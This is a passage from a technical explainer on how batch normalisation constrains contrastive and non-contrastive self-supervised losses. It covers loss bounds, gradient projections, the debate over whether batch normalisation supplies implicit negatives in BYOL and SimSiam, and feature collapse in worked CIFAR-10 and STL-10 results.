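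The negatives follow from the same sums. Each set of copies adds up to the zero vector, so the inner products between all first copies and all second copies add up to zero. The mean over negative pairs must then be $-p/(B-1)$. Subtracting the positive mean from the negative mean, the loss that fell without limit in the previous section, now gives

$$-\frac{p}{B-1}-p=-\frac{B}{B-1}\,p\;\ge\;-\frac{B}{B-1}\,D$$

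With 128 features and 256 photographs, it can't go below −128.5.

BN restores a lower bound to the decoupled loss of Yeh et al., which lost its bound when they removed the positive pair from the denominator. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is at least the mean exponent plus the logarithm of the number of terms. Averaged over the batch, the decoupled loss is therefore at least $-\frac{B}{B-1}\frac{D}{\tau}+\log(B-1)$. At a temperature of 1 and the sizes above, this bound is about −123, compared with 3.5 for unit-length embeddings. It is lower because embeddings typically have length $\sqrt{128}\approx 11$ after BN instead of 1. A temperature chosen for cosines would make the softmax far too sharp unless one also divides the inner products by $D$.

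### Squared distances that add up to a constant

For distances, BN has a more surprising consequence. Expanding the square and summing over all ordered pairs in the batch gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\|z_i-z_j\|^2=2B\sum_i\|z_i\|^2-2\,\Big\|\sum_i z_i\Big\|^2=2B\cdot BD-0=2B^2D$$

The total squared distance after BN doesn't depend on the encoder, so one pair can move apart only if others move closer together. In the three-input table, the squared distances after BN are 6 between A and B, 1.5 between A and C, and 10.5 between B and C. They add up to 18, or 36 if we count each pair in both orders, as the formula does. Changing C's first feature from 3 to 5 changes the distances to 7.3, 4.1 and 6.6, which also add up to 18.

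A negative term that averages squared distances over all pairs is therefore a constant and has no gradient. Contrastive losses usually leave the positive pairs out of that average, which changes the result slightly. If a batch of $B$ embeddings contains both copies of $B/2$ photographs, the negative pairs account for $2B^2D$ minus whatever the positive pairs use up. With $q$ as the mean squared distance of positive pairs, the plain subtraction of distances becomes

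$$L=q-\frac{2B^2D-Bq}{B(B-2)}=\frac{B-1}{B-2}\,q-\frac{2BD}{B-2}$$

Only $q$ depends on the encoder, so the loss reduces to an attraction term multiplied by a number just above one. Without BN, attraction alone leads to complete collapse. BN prevents this because it holds every feature's variance at one, whereas embeddings that all coincide would have variance zero. BN thus replaces the negative pairs in preventing collapse. Researchers have disputed whether it also does so in BYOL, a method that trains without negative pairs.

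Tian (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Nonlinearity in Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning*, reaches the same conclusion from the pair weights of his earlier framework. With equal weights and a very large batch, the weighted subtraction measures how much the average embedding of a photograph's altered copies varies from one photograph to the next. This variance and the variance among copies of the same photograph add up to the feature's total variance. Since BN holds the total at one, increasing the variance between photographs is equivalent to reducing the variance among copies.

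Most contrastive losses weight the pairs unequally, and their negative terms still affect the features after BN. Consider a term that averages $\exp(-0.1\,d^2)$ over the negative pairs, where $d$ is the distance. The exponential drops steeply for close pairs and hardly at all for distant ones, so moving a close pair apart lowers the average more than moving a distant pair closer raises it. For the three inputs of the table the average is 0.586, and after the change to C it is 0.554. It can't fall below 0.549, the value for an equilateral triangle, in which all three squared distances are 6. BN fixes the sum of the squared distances, and minimising a term like this one tends to make them equal. The softmax in InfoNCE has a similar effect because it gives close negatives most of the weight.

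### The backward pass

We can also see the constraint in the gradients that reach the encoder. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the normalised value $u_i$. A change in $h_i$ affects $u_i$ directly, but it also changes the mean and standard deviation, and through them every other output in the batch. Adding up the three effects gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}=\frac1\sigma\Big(g_i-\overline{g}-u_i\,\overline{g\,u}\Big)$$

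where a bar marks an average over the batch. In matrix form this is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\frac1\sigma\,P\,g,\qquad P=I-\frac1B\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}-\frac1B\,u\,u^{\top}$$

with $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of all ones. The vectors $\mathbf 1$ and $u$ are perpendicular, and both have squared length $B$. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* uses these facts to show that $P$ is an orthogonal projection: it deletes the parts of the gradient that lie along $\mathbf 1$ and along $u$ and leaves the rest alone. *A theoretical framework for deep locally connected ReLU network* (2018) had already described the BN gradient in these geometric terms. A step along $\mathbf 1$ would shift the whole feature, and a step along $u$ would stretch it. These are the two changes that BN cancels in the forward pass, so the encoder gets no signal to make them.

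The first feature of the three-input table has normalised values −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Suppose the gradient at the output is (1, 0, 0), so that the loss depends only on A's value. The projection changes the gradient to (0.5, 0, −0.5), and dividing by the standard deviation gives (0.35, 0, −0.35). Gradient descent therefore cannot lower A's value without raising C's by the same amount. In a batch of three, this change and its reverse are the only kinds possible. In a batch of $B$ inputs, each feature's values can change in $B-2$ independent directions.

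For the negative term that sums squared distances over all pairs, the gradient at the output is $-4B\,u_i$. It points exactly along $u$, and the projection reduces it to zero, in agreement with the constant sum. For other losses the reduction is partial. *Analysis on Gradient Propagation in Batch Normalized Residual Networks* (2018) derives the variance of the gradient that remains, which in the present notation is

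$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\operatorname{Var}(g)-\big(\overline{g\,u}\big)^2\Big)$$

The projection therefore removes a share of the gradient's variance equal to the squared correlation between the gradient and the normalised feature. This share is 1 for the squared distances, whose gradient only stretches the feature. It is small for a loss whose gradient mainly rearranges the feature's values within the batch.

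*Batch Normalization Is Blind to the First and Second Derivatives* (2022) extends this reasoning to losses in general by expanding the loss around the batch mean. The gradient of the linear part is the same for every input, so it lies along $\mathbf 1$ and BN removes it. BN also removes the gradient of the quadratic part for a single feature, which is proportional to $u$. Quadratic terms that multiply two different features can survive because, as the matrix form in *Beyond BatchNorm* (2021) shows, each feature's gradient loses only the component along that feature's own normalised values. If the gradient for feature 1 points along feature 2, BN removes it only to the extent that the two features are correlated. A loss can therefore still push correlated features apart after BN.

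### The two-feature example with BN

In the previous section's example, the encoder computed $z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the loss drove the weights to infinity. Cai, Li and Shen (2019), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Batch Normalization on Gradient Descent*, show that with BN, the output of such a linear encoder is $w^{\top}x/\sqrt{w^{\top}Hw}$ if the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix $H$. Here the two input features are independent with variance 1, so BN divides $z$ by $\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$. We use the same batch statistics for both copies of an input, and a batch large enough for the sample variance to match the true variance.

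The mean squared distance of negative pairs is then 2 for any weights and drops out. What remains is the distance of positive pairs:

$$L=\frac{0.1\,w_1^2+0.9\,w_2^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2}$$

This is a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.9, so it always lies between them. The stable feature wins, at a cost of 0.1, when $w_2=0$. Multiplying both weights by 1,000 changes nothing. With the same start and the same learning rate of 0.1 as before, gradient descent gives:

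| Step | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Length of the weight vector | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.79 | 1.420 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.58 | 1.424 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 0.28 | 1.427 | 0.13 |

Without BN, the loss had fallen to −751,000 by step 20, almost entirely because the weights grew. With BN, the loss changes only when the direction of the weights changes. The weights still lengthen a little, because each step is at right angles to the weight vector, but the extra length doesn't affect the loss. With infinitely small steps the length wouldn't change, as Tian proves for weights below a unit-length or layer normalisation.

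The unnormalised run had turned further by step 20. Its weights would score 0.11 on the new loss, against 0.13 here. This difference is weak evidence about the two methods, because under BN the effect of a learning rate depends on the length of the starting weights. Cai and colleagues show that multiplying the starting weights by $r$ and the learning rate by $r^2$ produces the same run up to scale. Starting at half the length with a learning rate of 0.1 is equivalent to the start above with a rate of 0.4. For least-squares regression, they prove that gradient descent with BN converges at any learning rate for the weights, as long as the rate for a separate scale parameter is between 0 and 1.

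Since $H$ appears under the square root, BN fixes the variance of the output rather than the length of the weights. The two constraints agree in the example only because both inputs have variance 1. Suppose we record the stable feature in units ten times as large, so its variance drops to 0.01 and the variance of its difference between copies drops to 0.001. If we fixed the length of the weights, the plain subtraction would then favour the unstable feature, with a loss of −1.1 against −0.019. With BN, the stable feature still has a loss of 0.1 and the unstable one 0.9.

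Adding a second output to the encoder would gain nothing. The loss would be a sum of two such fractions, each lowest for the stable feature, so both outputs would learn that feature. Tian finds that in linear encoders of any width under this kind of constraint, every output learns the same dominant direction, whatever the starting weights.

### The learned scale and the small constant

A standard BN layer also has a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. The shift doesn't affect the loss here because it cancels out of every distance, but the scale can undo the constraint. In the two-feature example, the scale multiplies every squared distance by $\gamma^2$, so the negative term is no longer constant and the full loss is $\gamma^2(q-2)$, where $q$ is the fraction from before. Since $q-2$ is negative, a larger $\gamma$ always lowers the loss. Once the encoder has found the stable feature,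 $q$ is 0.1 and each step at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies $\gamma$ by 1.38. Without BN, $w_1$ grew at the same rate, so the growth has moved from the encoder's weights to $\gamma$. A linear layer between BN and the loss would allow the same growth.

How much harm the learned scale $\gamma$ does depends on the loss. The regression problem of Cai and his co-workers also has a learned scale after BN, but its loss contains the square of that scale and is minimised at a finite scale because the targets have a fixed size. With InfoNCE and inner products, a scale shared by all features acts as a learned temperature, $\tau/\gamma^2$, and the loss is still bounded below by zero. The plain subtraction and the decoupled loss can decrease without bound unless one fixes $\gamma$ at a constant or normalises after applying it.

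The constant $\epsilon$ causes trouble at the other end of the scale. With $\epsilon$ under the square root, the variance of the output is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$$

which is always below one. Growing features therefore can't get past the old bounds, and $\epsilon$ does nothing to bring back divergence. Shrinking features are another matter. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, a common default, a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 comes out with variance 0.999. At 0.01 the output variance is 0.91, and at 0.001 it is only 0.09.

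In the example with only the attraction term, the starting weights $w_1=w_2$ give a loss of 0.5. If the encoder keeps that direction but shrinks its output to a standard deviation of 0.001, the loss drops to 0.045, which is lower than the 0.1 of the best possible direction at normal size. As the output shrinks to zero, so does the loss, and the encoder again collapses completely.

Whether training shrinks a feature towards zero depends on the feature's initial scale. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) derives the gradient with $\epsilon$ for layer normalisation, and the same algebra applies to one feature over a batch. With $\epsilon$ included, a fraction $\epsilon/(\sigma^2+\epsilon)$ of the gradient's component along $u$ remains after the projection. At a standard deviation of 1, this fraction is about one part in 100,000, so the pull towards smaller features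 is negligible. When $\sigma^2$ equals $\epsilon$, it is one half. The pull therefore matters only for features that are already tiny, for instance because of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step.

Negative pairs become useful again when $\sigma^2$ is not much larger than $\epsilon$. The sum of squared distances then rises with the output variance instead of staying constant, so the plain subtraction rewards larger features. This reward fades once $\sigma^2$ is well above $\epsilon$. An attraction term alone provides no such reward, so it does not protect the features from shrinking.

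### Methods built on the constraint

Some methods, all from 2022, use BN precisely to fix the size of a network's output. Pacchiardi and Dutta (2022), in *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference*, do so for an output whose size would otherwise drift. Their subject is scientific simulators, such as weather models, that can generate data for given parameter values but can't state how probable the data are. They approximate that probability with two networks, one for the data $x$ and one for the parameters $\theta$:

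$$p(x\mid\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\eta(\theta)^{\top}f(x)\big)$$

Multiplying $f$ by ten and dividing $\eta$ by ten leaves the inner product unchanged, as with the picture and caption embeddings in the previous section. This doesn't cause divergence, because growth doesn't lower the loss here. But Pacchiardi and Dutta expect the free scale to make training harder, so they put a BN layer on the output of $\eta$. They fix the layer's scale at 1 and its shift at 0, since learning these values would reintroduce the freedom they want to remove.

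Batch normalisation is only a partial remedy, because one can multiply $f$ by any invertible matrix $A$ and $\eta$ by the inverse of its transpose without changing the inner product. For $D$ features, such a matrix has $D^2$ free entries, and fixing the $D$ variances removes only $D$ of these degrees of freedom. Pacchiardi and Dutta still divide each component of $f$ by its standard deviation before using $f$ to compare simulated with observed data, so that no component dominates through size alone. They also warn that if training is unstable, the running averages that replace the batch statistics in testing lag behind the network, and the test loss can fluctuate until training settles. They suggest updating the averages faster or passing the training data through the network once more before testing.

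In the second method, growth would lower the loss without limit. Deng, Shi and Zhu (2022), in *NeuralEF*, train networks to approximate the eigenfunctions of a kernel. A kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and we can think of it as a matrix with a row and a column for every possible input. Its eigenfunctions correspond to the eigenvectors of that matrix, and the leading ones capture the main patterns of similarity. For the $j$-th function $\psi_j$, the method maximises

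$$R_{jj}-\sum_{i<j}\frac{R_{ij}^2}{R_{ii}},\qquad R_{ij}=\operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,x'}\;\psi_i(x)\,\kappa(x,x')\,\psi_j(x')$$

The first part of the objective rewards giving similar values to similar inputs. The second is a penalty that stops $\psi_j$ from repeating an earlier function. Doubling $\psi_j$ quadruples both parts, so if the objective is positive, scaling up $\psi_j$ increases it without limit, despite the penalty.

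Deng and his co-workers close this escape with a layer that they call L2 batch normalisation:

$$h_i^{\text{out}}=\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac1B\sum_{l=1}^{B}h_l^2}}$$

L2 batch normalisation divides each output by its root mean square over the batch, so that its mean square is one, as required for an eigenfunction. The layer has no learned scale and, unlike BN, doesn't subtract the mean. An earlier method, Spectral Inference Networks, also constrained the functions to be uncorrelated, meaning that the mean product of any two is zero, but this took a matrix decomposition at every training step. L2 batch normalisation constrains only the mean squares and leaves the penalty to make the functions uncorrelated.

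On two classical kernels, the learned functions were more accurate than those from Spectral Inference Networks and as good as those from the Nyström method, a standard approximation that decomposes the matrix of similarities between training examples. Training also worked on a kernel matrix with 500,000 rows and columns, where it took half a day. Eigenfunctions whose eigenvalue was around 1% of the largest were difficult to learn. The comparison with Spectral Inference Networks changes both the objective and the normaliser, so it doesn't show how much the normaliser contributed.

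Leaving the mean in place allows the embeddings to collapse to a single point. The squared norms still add up to $B\cdot D$, so the embeddings can neither diverge nor shrink to zero. But the vectors no longer have to add up to zero, so the sum of squared distances can take any value from 0 to $2B^2D$. For example, an output that is 5 for every input becomes 1 for every input. This constant output carries no information but satisfies the constraint, whereas BN would rule it out.

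The constraint matters in *Neural Eigenfunctions Are Structured Representation Learners* (Deng, Cui and colleagues, 2022), which adapts the method to learn image features. Its kernel compares how often two images arise as altered copies of the same photograph with how often they would be paired by chance. With this kernel, $R_{ij}$ reduces to the mean of $\psi_i(x)\,\psi_j(x^{+})$ over positive pairs. A single network computes all the functions, and its loss rewards agreement between copies in each output and penalises squared products between different outputs. The loss has no separate term for negative pairs. In the version that orders the outputs by importance, the gradient for the first output contains no penalty, so that output would keep growing without the normaliser.

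With the normaliser, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits each output's reward to one. A constant output reaches this limit, so it is an optimal solution for the first output. The penalty then replaces the mean subtraction that the normaliser omits from BN. The product of a later output with the constant averages to that output's mean, so penalising the square of this average pushes the mean towards zero. One output can therefore become constant without the others doing so.

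On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained in this way for 100 epochs, with 8,192 outputs and a batch size of 2,048, reached 68.4% in linear evaluation, compared with 66.5% for SimCLR at a batch size of 4,096. Deng and colleagues also tested the spectral contrastive loss, which rewards high inner products for positive pairs and penalises squared inner products for negative pairs. With 2,048 outputs, the spectral loss reached 63.0% at a batch size of 256, compared with 60.5% for their method, and 66.5% at a batch size of 2,048, compared with 66.8%. Their method may well need large batches because batch normalisation estimates the size of each output from the batch, although the penalty on products of outputs also depends on batch averages.

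With 8,192 outputs, the spectral contrastive loss failed to converge and returned NaN, while the normalised method gave its best result. The squared penalty on negative pairs already stops the spectral loss from rewarding endless growth, so the lack of a normaliser to prevent such growth doesn't explain the failure. There must be some other cause, such as a learning rate too high for so many outputs.

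## Whether batch normalisation replaces negative samples

BN directly before the loss fixes the total squared distance in a batch, so it can prevent collapse without negative pairs. BYOL trains only on positive pairs and applies BN one layer earlier. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether BN still replaces negative pairs in this position.

### How BYOL trains

In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) started by freezing a network with random weights, whose features scored 1.4% in linear evaluation on ImageNet, and training a second network to predict its outputs. The second network scored 18.8%. Since a network can learn much better features than those of its target, one could use the improved network as the next target and repeat.

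BYOL does this continuously with two networks. The online network consists of an encoder, a projection head and a predictor, which is another small network. The target network has an encoder and a projection head of the same shape, but no predictor. One altered copy of a photograph goes through the online network, giving a prediction $p$, and the other goes through the target network, giving an embedding $z'$. The loss is the squared distance between the two after scaling both to length one:

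$$\ell=\left\|\frac{p}{\|p\|}-\frac{z'}{\|z'\|}\right\|^2=2-2\cos(p,z')$$

Gradient descent changes only the online network, because a stop-gradient treats $z'$ as a constant. After every step, each weight in the target network moves a small fraction of the way towards its online counterpart. The fraction starts at 0.004 and falls to zero by the end of training.

With a ResNet-50 trained for 1,000 epochs, BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR. Yet BYOL's loss would be zero if both networks gave the same vector for every image. Grill and colleagues hypothesised that the predictor and the slow target prevent this collapse. The best possible predictor outputs the average target given the online embedding, so the remaining loss is the variance in the target that the embedding doesn't explain. A constant embedding explains none of it, so they expected training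 to move away from collapse. This argument assumes a nearly optimal predictor.

### The implicit-negative hypothesis

Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht built a version of BYOL from code for MoCo, a contrastive method whose projection head has no BN. It learned nothing useful until they added BN to the projection head and the predictor. They explain this result in Imbue's 2020 blog post *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)*.

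After BN, the next layer receives a description of how an image differs from the average of its batch. Comparing an embedding with that average has the same effect as comparing it with all the others, at least for inner products with equal weights:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}z^{\top}z_j=z^{\top}\bar z$$

The other images in the batch therefore act as negatives, even though the loss does not include them. If the embeddings start to coincide, BN spreads them out again. On this view, BYOL is a contrastive method and should collapse without BN.

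The step from many negatives to their average has experimental support. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, trained a network with a simple loss that pulls each unit-length embedding towards its partner and pushes it away from one random negative. They split the negative's embedding into the batch average and a remainder. Pushing away from the whole negative gave an accuracy of 36.2%, and pushing away from the average alone gave 47.4%. With only the remainder, the network collapsed and accuracy dropped to 1%. The average is thus the part of a random negative that prevents collapse, and the remainder mostly adds noise. (InfoNCE gives close negatives extra weight, so its negatives do more than this.)

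The argument that BN keeps the outputs spread out is weaker. Both small networks in BYOL apply BN after their first layer, and another linear layer follows. If that last layer's weights are zero, its output is just its bias, which is the same for every image, however widely BN has spread the hidden values. So the post is wrong that "batch normalization makes mode collapse impossible", at least for BN in this position. BN might still make collapse less likely during training, but experiments would have to test that.

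### Ten epochs on STL-10

Fetterman and Albrecht trained a ResNet-18 on STL-10, a set of small photographs, with a batch size of 256 and ordinary gradient descent with momentum. They varied only the normalisation in the two small networks and measured accuracy by linear evaluation after ten epochs:

| Projection head | Predictor | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BN | BN | 57.7 |
| BN | none | 55.3 |
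| none | BN | 48.0 |
| layer normalisation | layer normalisation | 29.4 |
| none | none | 28.3 |
| random features | | 28.8 |

One BN layer in either network was enough for learning. Layer normalisation, which uses no information from other images, did no better than random features. The same architecture without normalisation in the small networks reached 44.1% with an explicit contrastive loss, so the extra depth of the predictor did not prevent learning.

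They also checked for collapse directly by measuring cosine similarities between embeddings. In the small networks without normalisation, the average similarity was 0.9999 for both unrelated images and positive pairs. With BN, it was 0.27 for unrelated images and 0.88 for positive pairs. These similarities are better evidence of collapse than accuracy alone, because a network can score at chance for other reasons.

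The embeddings collapsed in these runs even though the encoder kept its BN layers. When training continued past ten epochs, the run without BN in the small networks gradually began to separate unrelated images. When BN was also removed from the encoder, the network learned nothing with the original optimiser.

After hearing from the BYOL team, Fetterman and Albrecht tried two changes to the fully BN-free version, LARS and weight decay. LARS, the optimiser in the original BYOL, adjusts the step size layer by layer. Either change restored some learning, though accuracy was much lower and depended on careful tuning. They concluded that BN was the most robust of several ways to avoid collapse. This is a weaker position than the claim that BYOL needs BN to supply negatives, since neither LARS nor weight decay compares images.

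### BYOL without batch statistics

The BYOL team responded with a short paper, *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (Richemond, Grill and colleagues, 2020). Part of its evidence supports the blog post. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, BYOL reached 73.2% accuracy after 300 epochs with BN in all three components and 72.1% with BN in the encoder alone. With layer normalisation throughout, BYOL scored 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, while SimCLR reached 68.0%. It therefore seemed that BYOL needed batch statistics and that a method with explicit negatives could work without them.

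One result fits the hypothesis badly. When the encoder had no normalisation, BN in the predictor alone gave 61.1%, but BN in the projection head alone gave 0.1%, even though both arrangements compare images within the batch. The comparison with SimCLR is also less clear without any normalisation. Richemond and colleagues write that SimCLR still performs reasonably well in that case, but their table lists 0.1%. If the table is right, explicit negatives aren't enough to train a badly scaled network either.

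Richemond and colleagues proposed that BN mainly compensates for poor initial weights. In a deep network without normalisation, signals can grow or shrink from layer to layer until training becomes difficult. In BYOL, this problem can also affect the target network, which then gives the online network poor targets to learn from.

To test this, they kept BN's effect on the starting scale and removed everything else. Before training, they ran one batch through the network with BN and recorded each feature's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They then deleted the BN layers but kept the learned scale and shift, starting from

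$$\gamma=\frac{\gamma_0}{\sigma},\qquad \beta=-\mu\gamma$$

so that a value $h$ becomes $\gamma h+\beta=\gamma_0(h-\mu)/\sigma$. Here $\gamma_0$ is 1, except at the end of each residual block, where it is 0 so that the block at first adds nothing to its input. At the start, the network treats its activations much as BN would. From then on, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are ordinary weights, and neither an image's output nor the gradient through it depends on the rest of the batch.

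After 1,000 epochs and a longer warm-up, this network reached 65.7%. The same architecture with no BN and standard initial weights scored 0.1%. BYOL can therefore avoid collapse without comparing samples within a batch. But the result is still 8.6 points below the 74.3% reached with BN, and implicit negatives could account for some of that gap.

A further experiment by Richemond and colleagues nearly closed the gap, reaching 73.9%. They replaced every BN layer with group normalisation, which splits a layer's channels into groups (16 here) and standardises each group using values from one image only. They also used weight standardisation, which subtracts the mean from each row of a weight matrix and divides by the row's standard deviation, so it uses no image statistics.

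This run used a different learning rate, weight decay and target network speed, so the 0.4-point gap isn't a precise measure of BN's effect. Still, the run shows that BYOL can match its usual accuracy almost exactly when no layer can compare images. Layer normalisation, which is group normalisation with a single group, also treats each image alone, but BYOL failed with it. The missing comparison therefore can't be the whole reason for those failures. We can't tell from this experiment whether the groups, the standardised weights or the new settings made the difference.

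### The predictor and the stop-gradient

BN alone doesn't prevent collapse in BYOL either. Grill and colleagues kept BN and removed other parts. Accuracy was 0.2% without the predictor, and 0.3% with the predictor but no separate target network, so that gradients flowed through both copies of the network.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, ran a cleaner test with SimSiam, a simplified BYOL that keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient but uses one encoder for both copies, with no slowly moving target. It reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet. When they removed only the stop-gradient, the loss went to its minimum, the embeddings became constant and accuracy fell to 0.1%. Both versions had the same BN layers, including one on the output of the projection head.

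Embeddings can collapse right after BN, and the learned shift is one way this can happen, because SimSiam scales embeddings to unit length afterwards. In the three-input table of the first section, the batch-normalised embeddings of A, B and C have pairwise cosines of −0.76, 0.50 and −0.94. Adding 10 to both features raises all three cosines above 0.997, although the distances between the embeddings before scaling stay the same.

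Removing BN from SimSiam's projection and prediction heads lowered accuracy to 34.6%, but the embeddings did not collapse. Adding BN to the heads' hidden layers raised accuracy to 67.4%, and adding it to the projection head's output as well gave 68.1%. Chen and He attributed the improvement to easier optimisation, as in supervised training. The runs of Richemond and colleagues show that BN is dispensable throughout the network, but these runs do not, because SimSiam's encoder kept its BN in all of them.

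Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explain how embeddings can stay spread out without BN or negatives. They analyse a small version of BYOL in which each network is a single matrix. Under simplifying assumptions, each direction of the embedding space evolves separately, with a predictor strength $p$ and an embedding variance $s$. If the target has caught up with the online network and both parts learn at the same rate, weight decay eventually makes $s=p^2$, and their equations reduce to

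$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\,\Big[p\,\big(1-(1+\sigma^2)\,p\big)-\eta\Big]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance that altering an image adds to each input feature, and $\eta$ is the weight decay. With $\sigma^2=1$ and a deliberately large $\eta=0.08$, the bracket is zero at $p=0.1$ and $p=0.4$, positive between them and negative outside that range. A direction that starts at $p=0.2$ grows until $p=0.4$, where its variance is 0.16, while one that starts at $p=0.05$ shrinks to zero.

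So the starting scale can determine whether a direction survives, even in a model that doesn't compare images. This agrees with Richemond and colleagues' results from correcting the initial weights, although we can't conclude from a linear model that the same mechanism operates in a ResNet-50. Tian and colleagues also prove that, in the version without a moving average, removing the stop-gradient makes the encoder's weights shrink to zero, under a mild condition on the size of the pull towards zero. Removing the predictor has the same effect.

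*The Edge of Orthogonality* (Richemond, Tam and colleagues, 2023) also emphasises the predictor's role in preventing collapse. It shows that the best linear predictor for a batch acts as a projection onto the directions that the online embeddings already occupy. In the paper's ImageNet runs, the number of directions that the trained predictor kept rose during training, whereas collapse would have made it fall.

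On this evidence, the strong form of the implicit-negative hypothesis is false, because BYOL doesn't need to compare each image with its batch. BN does make that comparison, and adding BN is enough to make training work in many setups that already have a predictor and a stop-gradient. But much of BN's benefit seems to come from setting a sensible scale at the start and making optimisation easier afterwards.

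### Norms of three million

BYOL's success or failure without BN is evidence about collapse. It doesn't show whether BN prevents divergence in a contrastive loss, because BYOL has no negative term and so its loss can't fall without limit as the features grow. Chen and He point out that a diverging loss can produce chance accuracy just as collapse can, so chance accuracy doesn't always show which failure occurred.

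Grill and colleagues ran one experiment on feature size, in which they replaced the unit-length scaling in BYOL's loss with other normalisers, or removed it, and trained for 300 epochs. Layer normalisation gave 72.5% accuracy, the same as unit-length scaling. With no normalisation in the loss, the embeddings' norms rose rapidly for about 100 epochs and then levelled off at around three million, but accuracy was 67.4%. BN without learned parameters gave only 65.3%.

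The growth can't have come from negative pairs being pushed apart. Multiplying both the predictions and the targets by ten would multiply this squared error by 100, so scaling both up increases the loss. Enormous features therefore don't prove that a loss is unbounded below, and they needn't ruin the representation. The poor result for BN also suggests that a normaliser that bounds a contrastive loss may not be the best choice in another method.

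### Recent work

The hypothesis still influences new work despite the evidence against its strong form. *Adapting Dense Vision-Language Relationships for Multi-label Classification with Partial Label* (2026) cites the finding that BN stops BYOL from collapsing and builds on it to add what it calls implicit contrastive learning to CLIP, a pretrained image-text model whose weights stay frozen. Even if the method works well, that wouldn't show that BYOL depends on BN.

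*Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (Lee and Lee, 2025) uses the asymmetry between the two branches of BYOL and SimSiam to introduce contrast implicitly, without a contrastive loss. It reports more stable training, good results with small batches and no collapse even without a predictor. Implicit contrast can therefore help these methods, even though they can train without it.

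Practical interest now centres on small batches. In the original experiments, BYOL's accuracy fell from 72.5% at a batch size of 4,096 to 59.7% at 64, and Grill and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to BN. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *IConE*, accept that BYOL can in theory work without BN, but note that standard versions weaken as batches shrink. Their method gives every training image its own learned vector and pushes these vectors apart across the whole dataset, while the encoder only has to match them. The repulsion therefore does not depend on which images share a batch, and on medical images the method trains stably even with one image per batch.

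## Degenerate solutions that survive batch normalisation

BN standardises each feature separately, so an encoder can still compute the same feature twice. In the two-feature example with BN, suppose the loss is the squared distance between positive pairs. Two copies of the stable feature $x_1$ give a loss of $0.1+0.1=0.2$, while one output of $x_1$ and one of $x_2$ give $0.1+0.9=1.0$, so the encoder minimises the loss by copying $x_1$ and discarding $x_2$. Both outputs have variance one, so the features neither grow nor shrink, but all the embeddings lie on a single line, which is the simplest form of dimensional collapse.

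Negative pairs only partly correct this. A term that averages $\exp(-0.1\,d^2)$ over the negative pairs favours embeddings that fill the plane. If the inputs are Gaussian, it equals 0.745 when the outputs are copies and 0.714 when they use different features. Using the second feature therefore lowers this term by 0.03 but raises the attraction term by 0.8, so copies still give the lower total loss at equal weights. Beitollahi, Setayesh and colleagues (2026), in *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning*, point out the same gap in InfoNCE. It trains the network to tell inputs apart but doesn't directly constrain how the features divide up the information, so several features may carry the same information.

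### Three runs on CIFAR-10

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, tested this with a deliberately bare method. A ResNet-18 with a projection head embeds two altered copies of each image, and the loss is the squared distance between them. There are no negative pairs, no predictor and no stop-gradient, so only the normaliser on the output can prevent collapse. (The experiment can't tell us about divergence, because an attraction term alone never rewards larger features.)

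They began with two outputs, so that they could plot the embeddings. Without a normaliser the embeddings fell onto a single point, and linear evaluation gave 28.56%. With BN they formed a line, and accuracy was 69.52%. Decorrelated BN, which also removes the correlation between the outputs, spread them over the plane and gave 72.45%. They then repeated the comparison with 128 outputs:

| Normaliser on the output | Final loss | Average standard deviation | Average absolute correlation | Linear accuracy (%) |
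|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 35.44 |
| BN | 7.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 70.85 |
| decorrelated BN | 39.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 84.41 |

The network with BN reached a lower loss than the one with decorrelation, but its features were worse. A feature with variance one adds $2(1-\rho)$ to the loss, where $\rho$ is the correlation between its values for the two copies. Over 128 features, the BN network's loss of 7.01 means an average $\rho$ of about 0.97, and the decorrelated network's loss of 39.04 means about 0.85. The BN network had found one property on which altered copies agree almost perfectly and had output it 128 times. Decorrelation made the network use less stable properties as well, which added 13.6 points of accuracy. With two outputs the gain was only 2.9 points, because decorrelation could add just one more feature.

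A network whose output embeddings lie on a line can still reach 70.85% accuracy on ten classes. Linear evaluation uses the features before the projection head, and these can vary in many more directions than the output.

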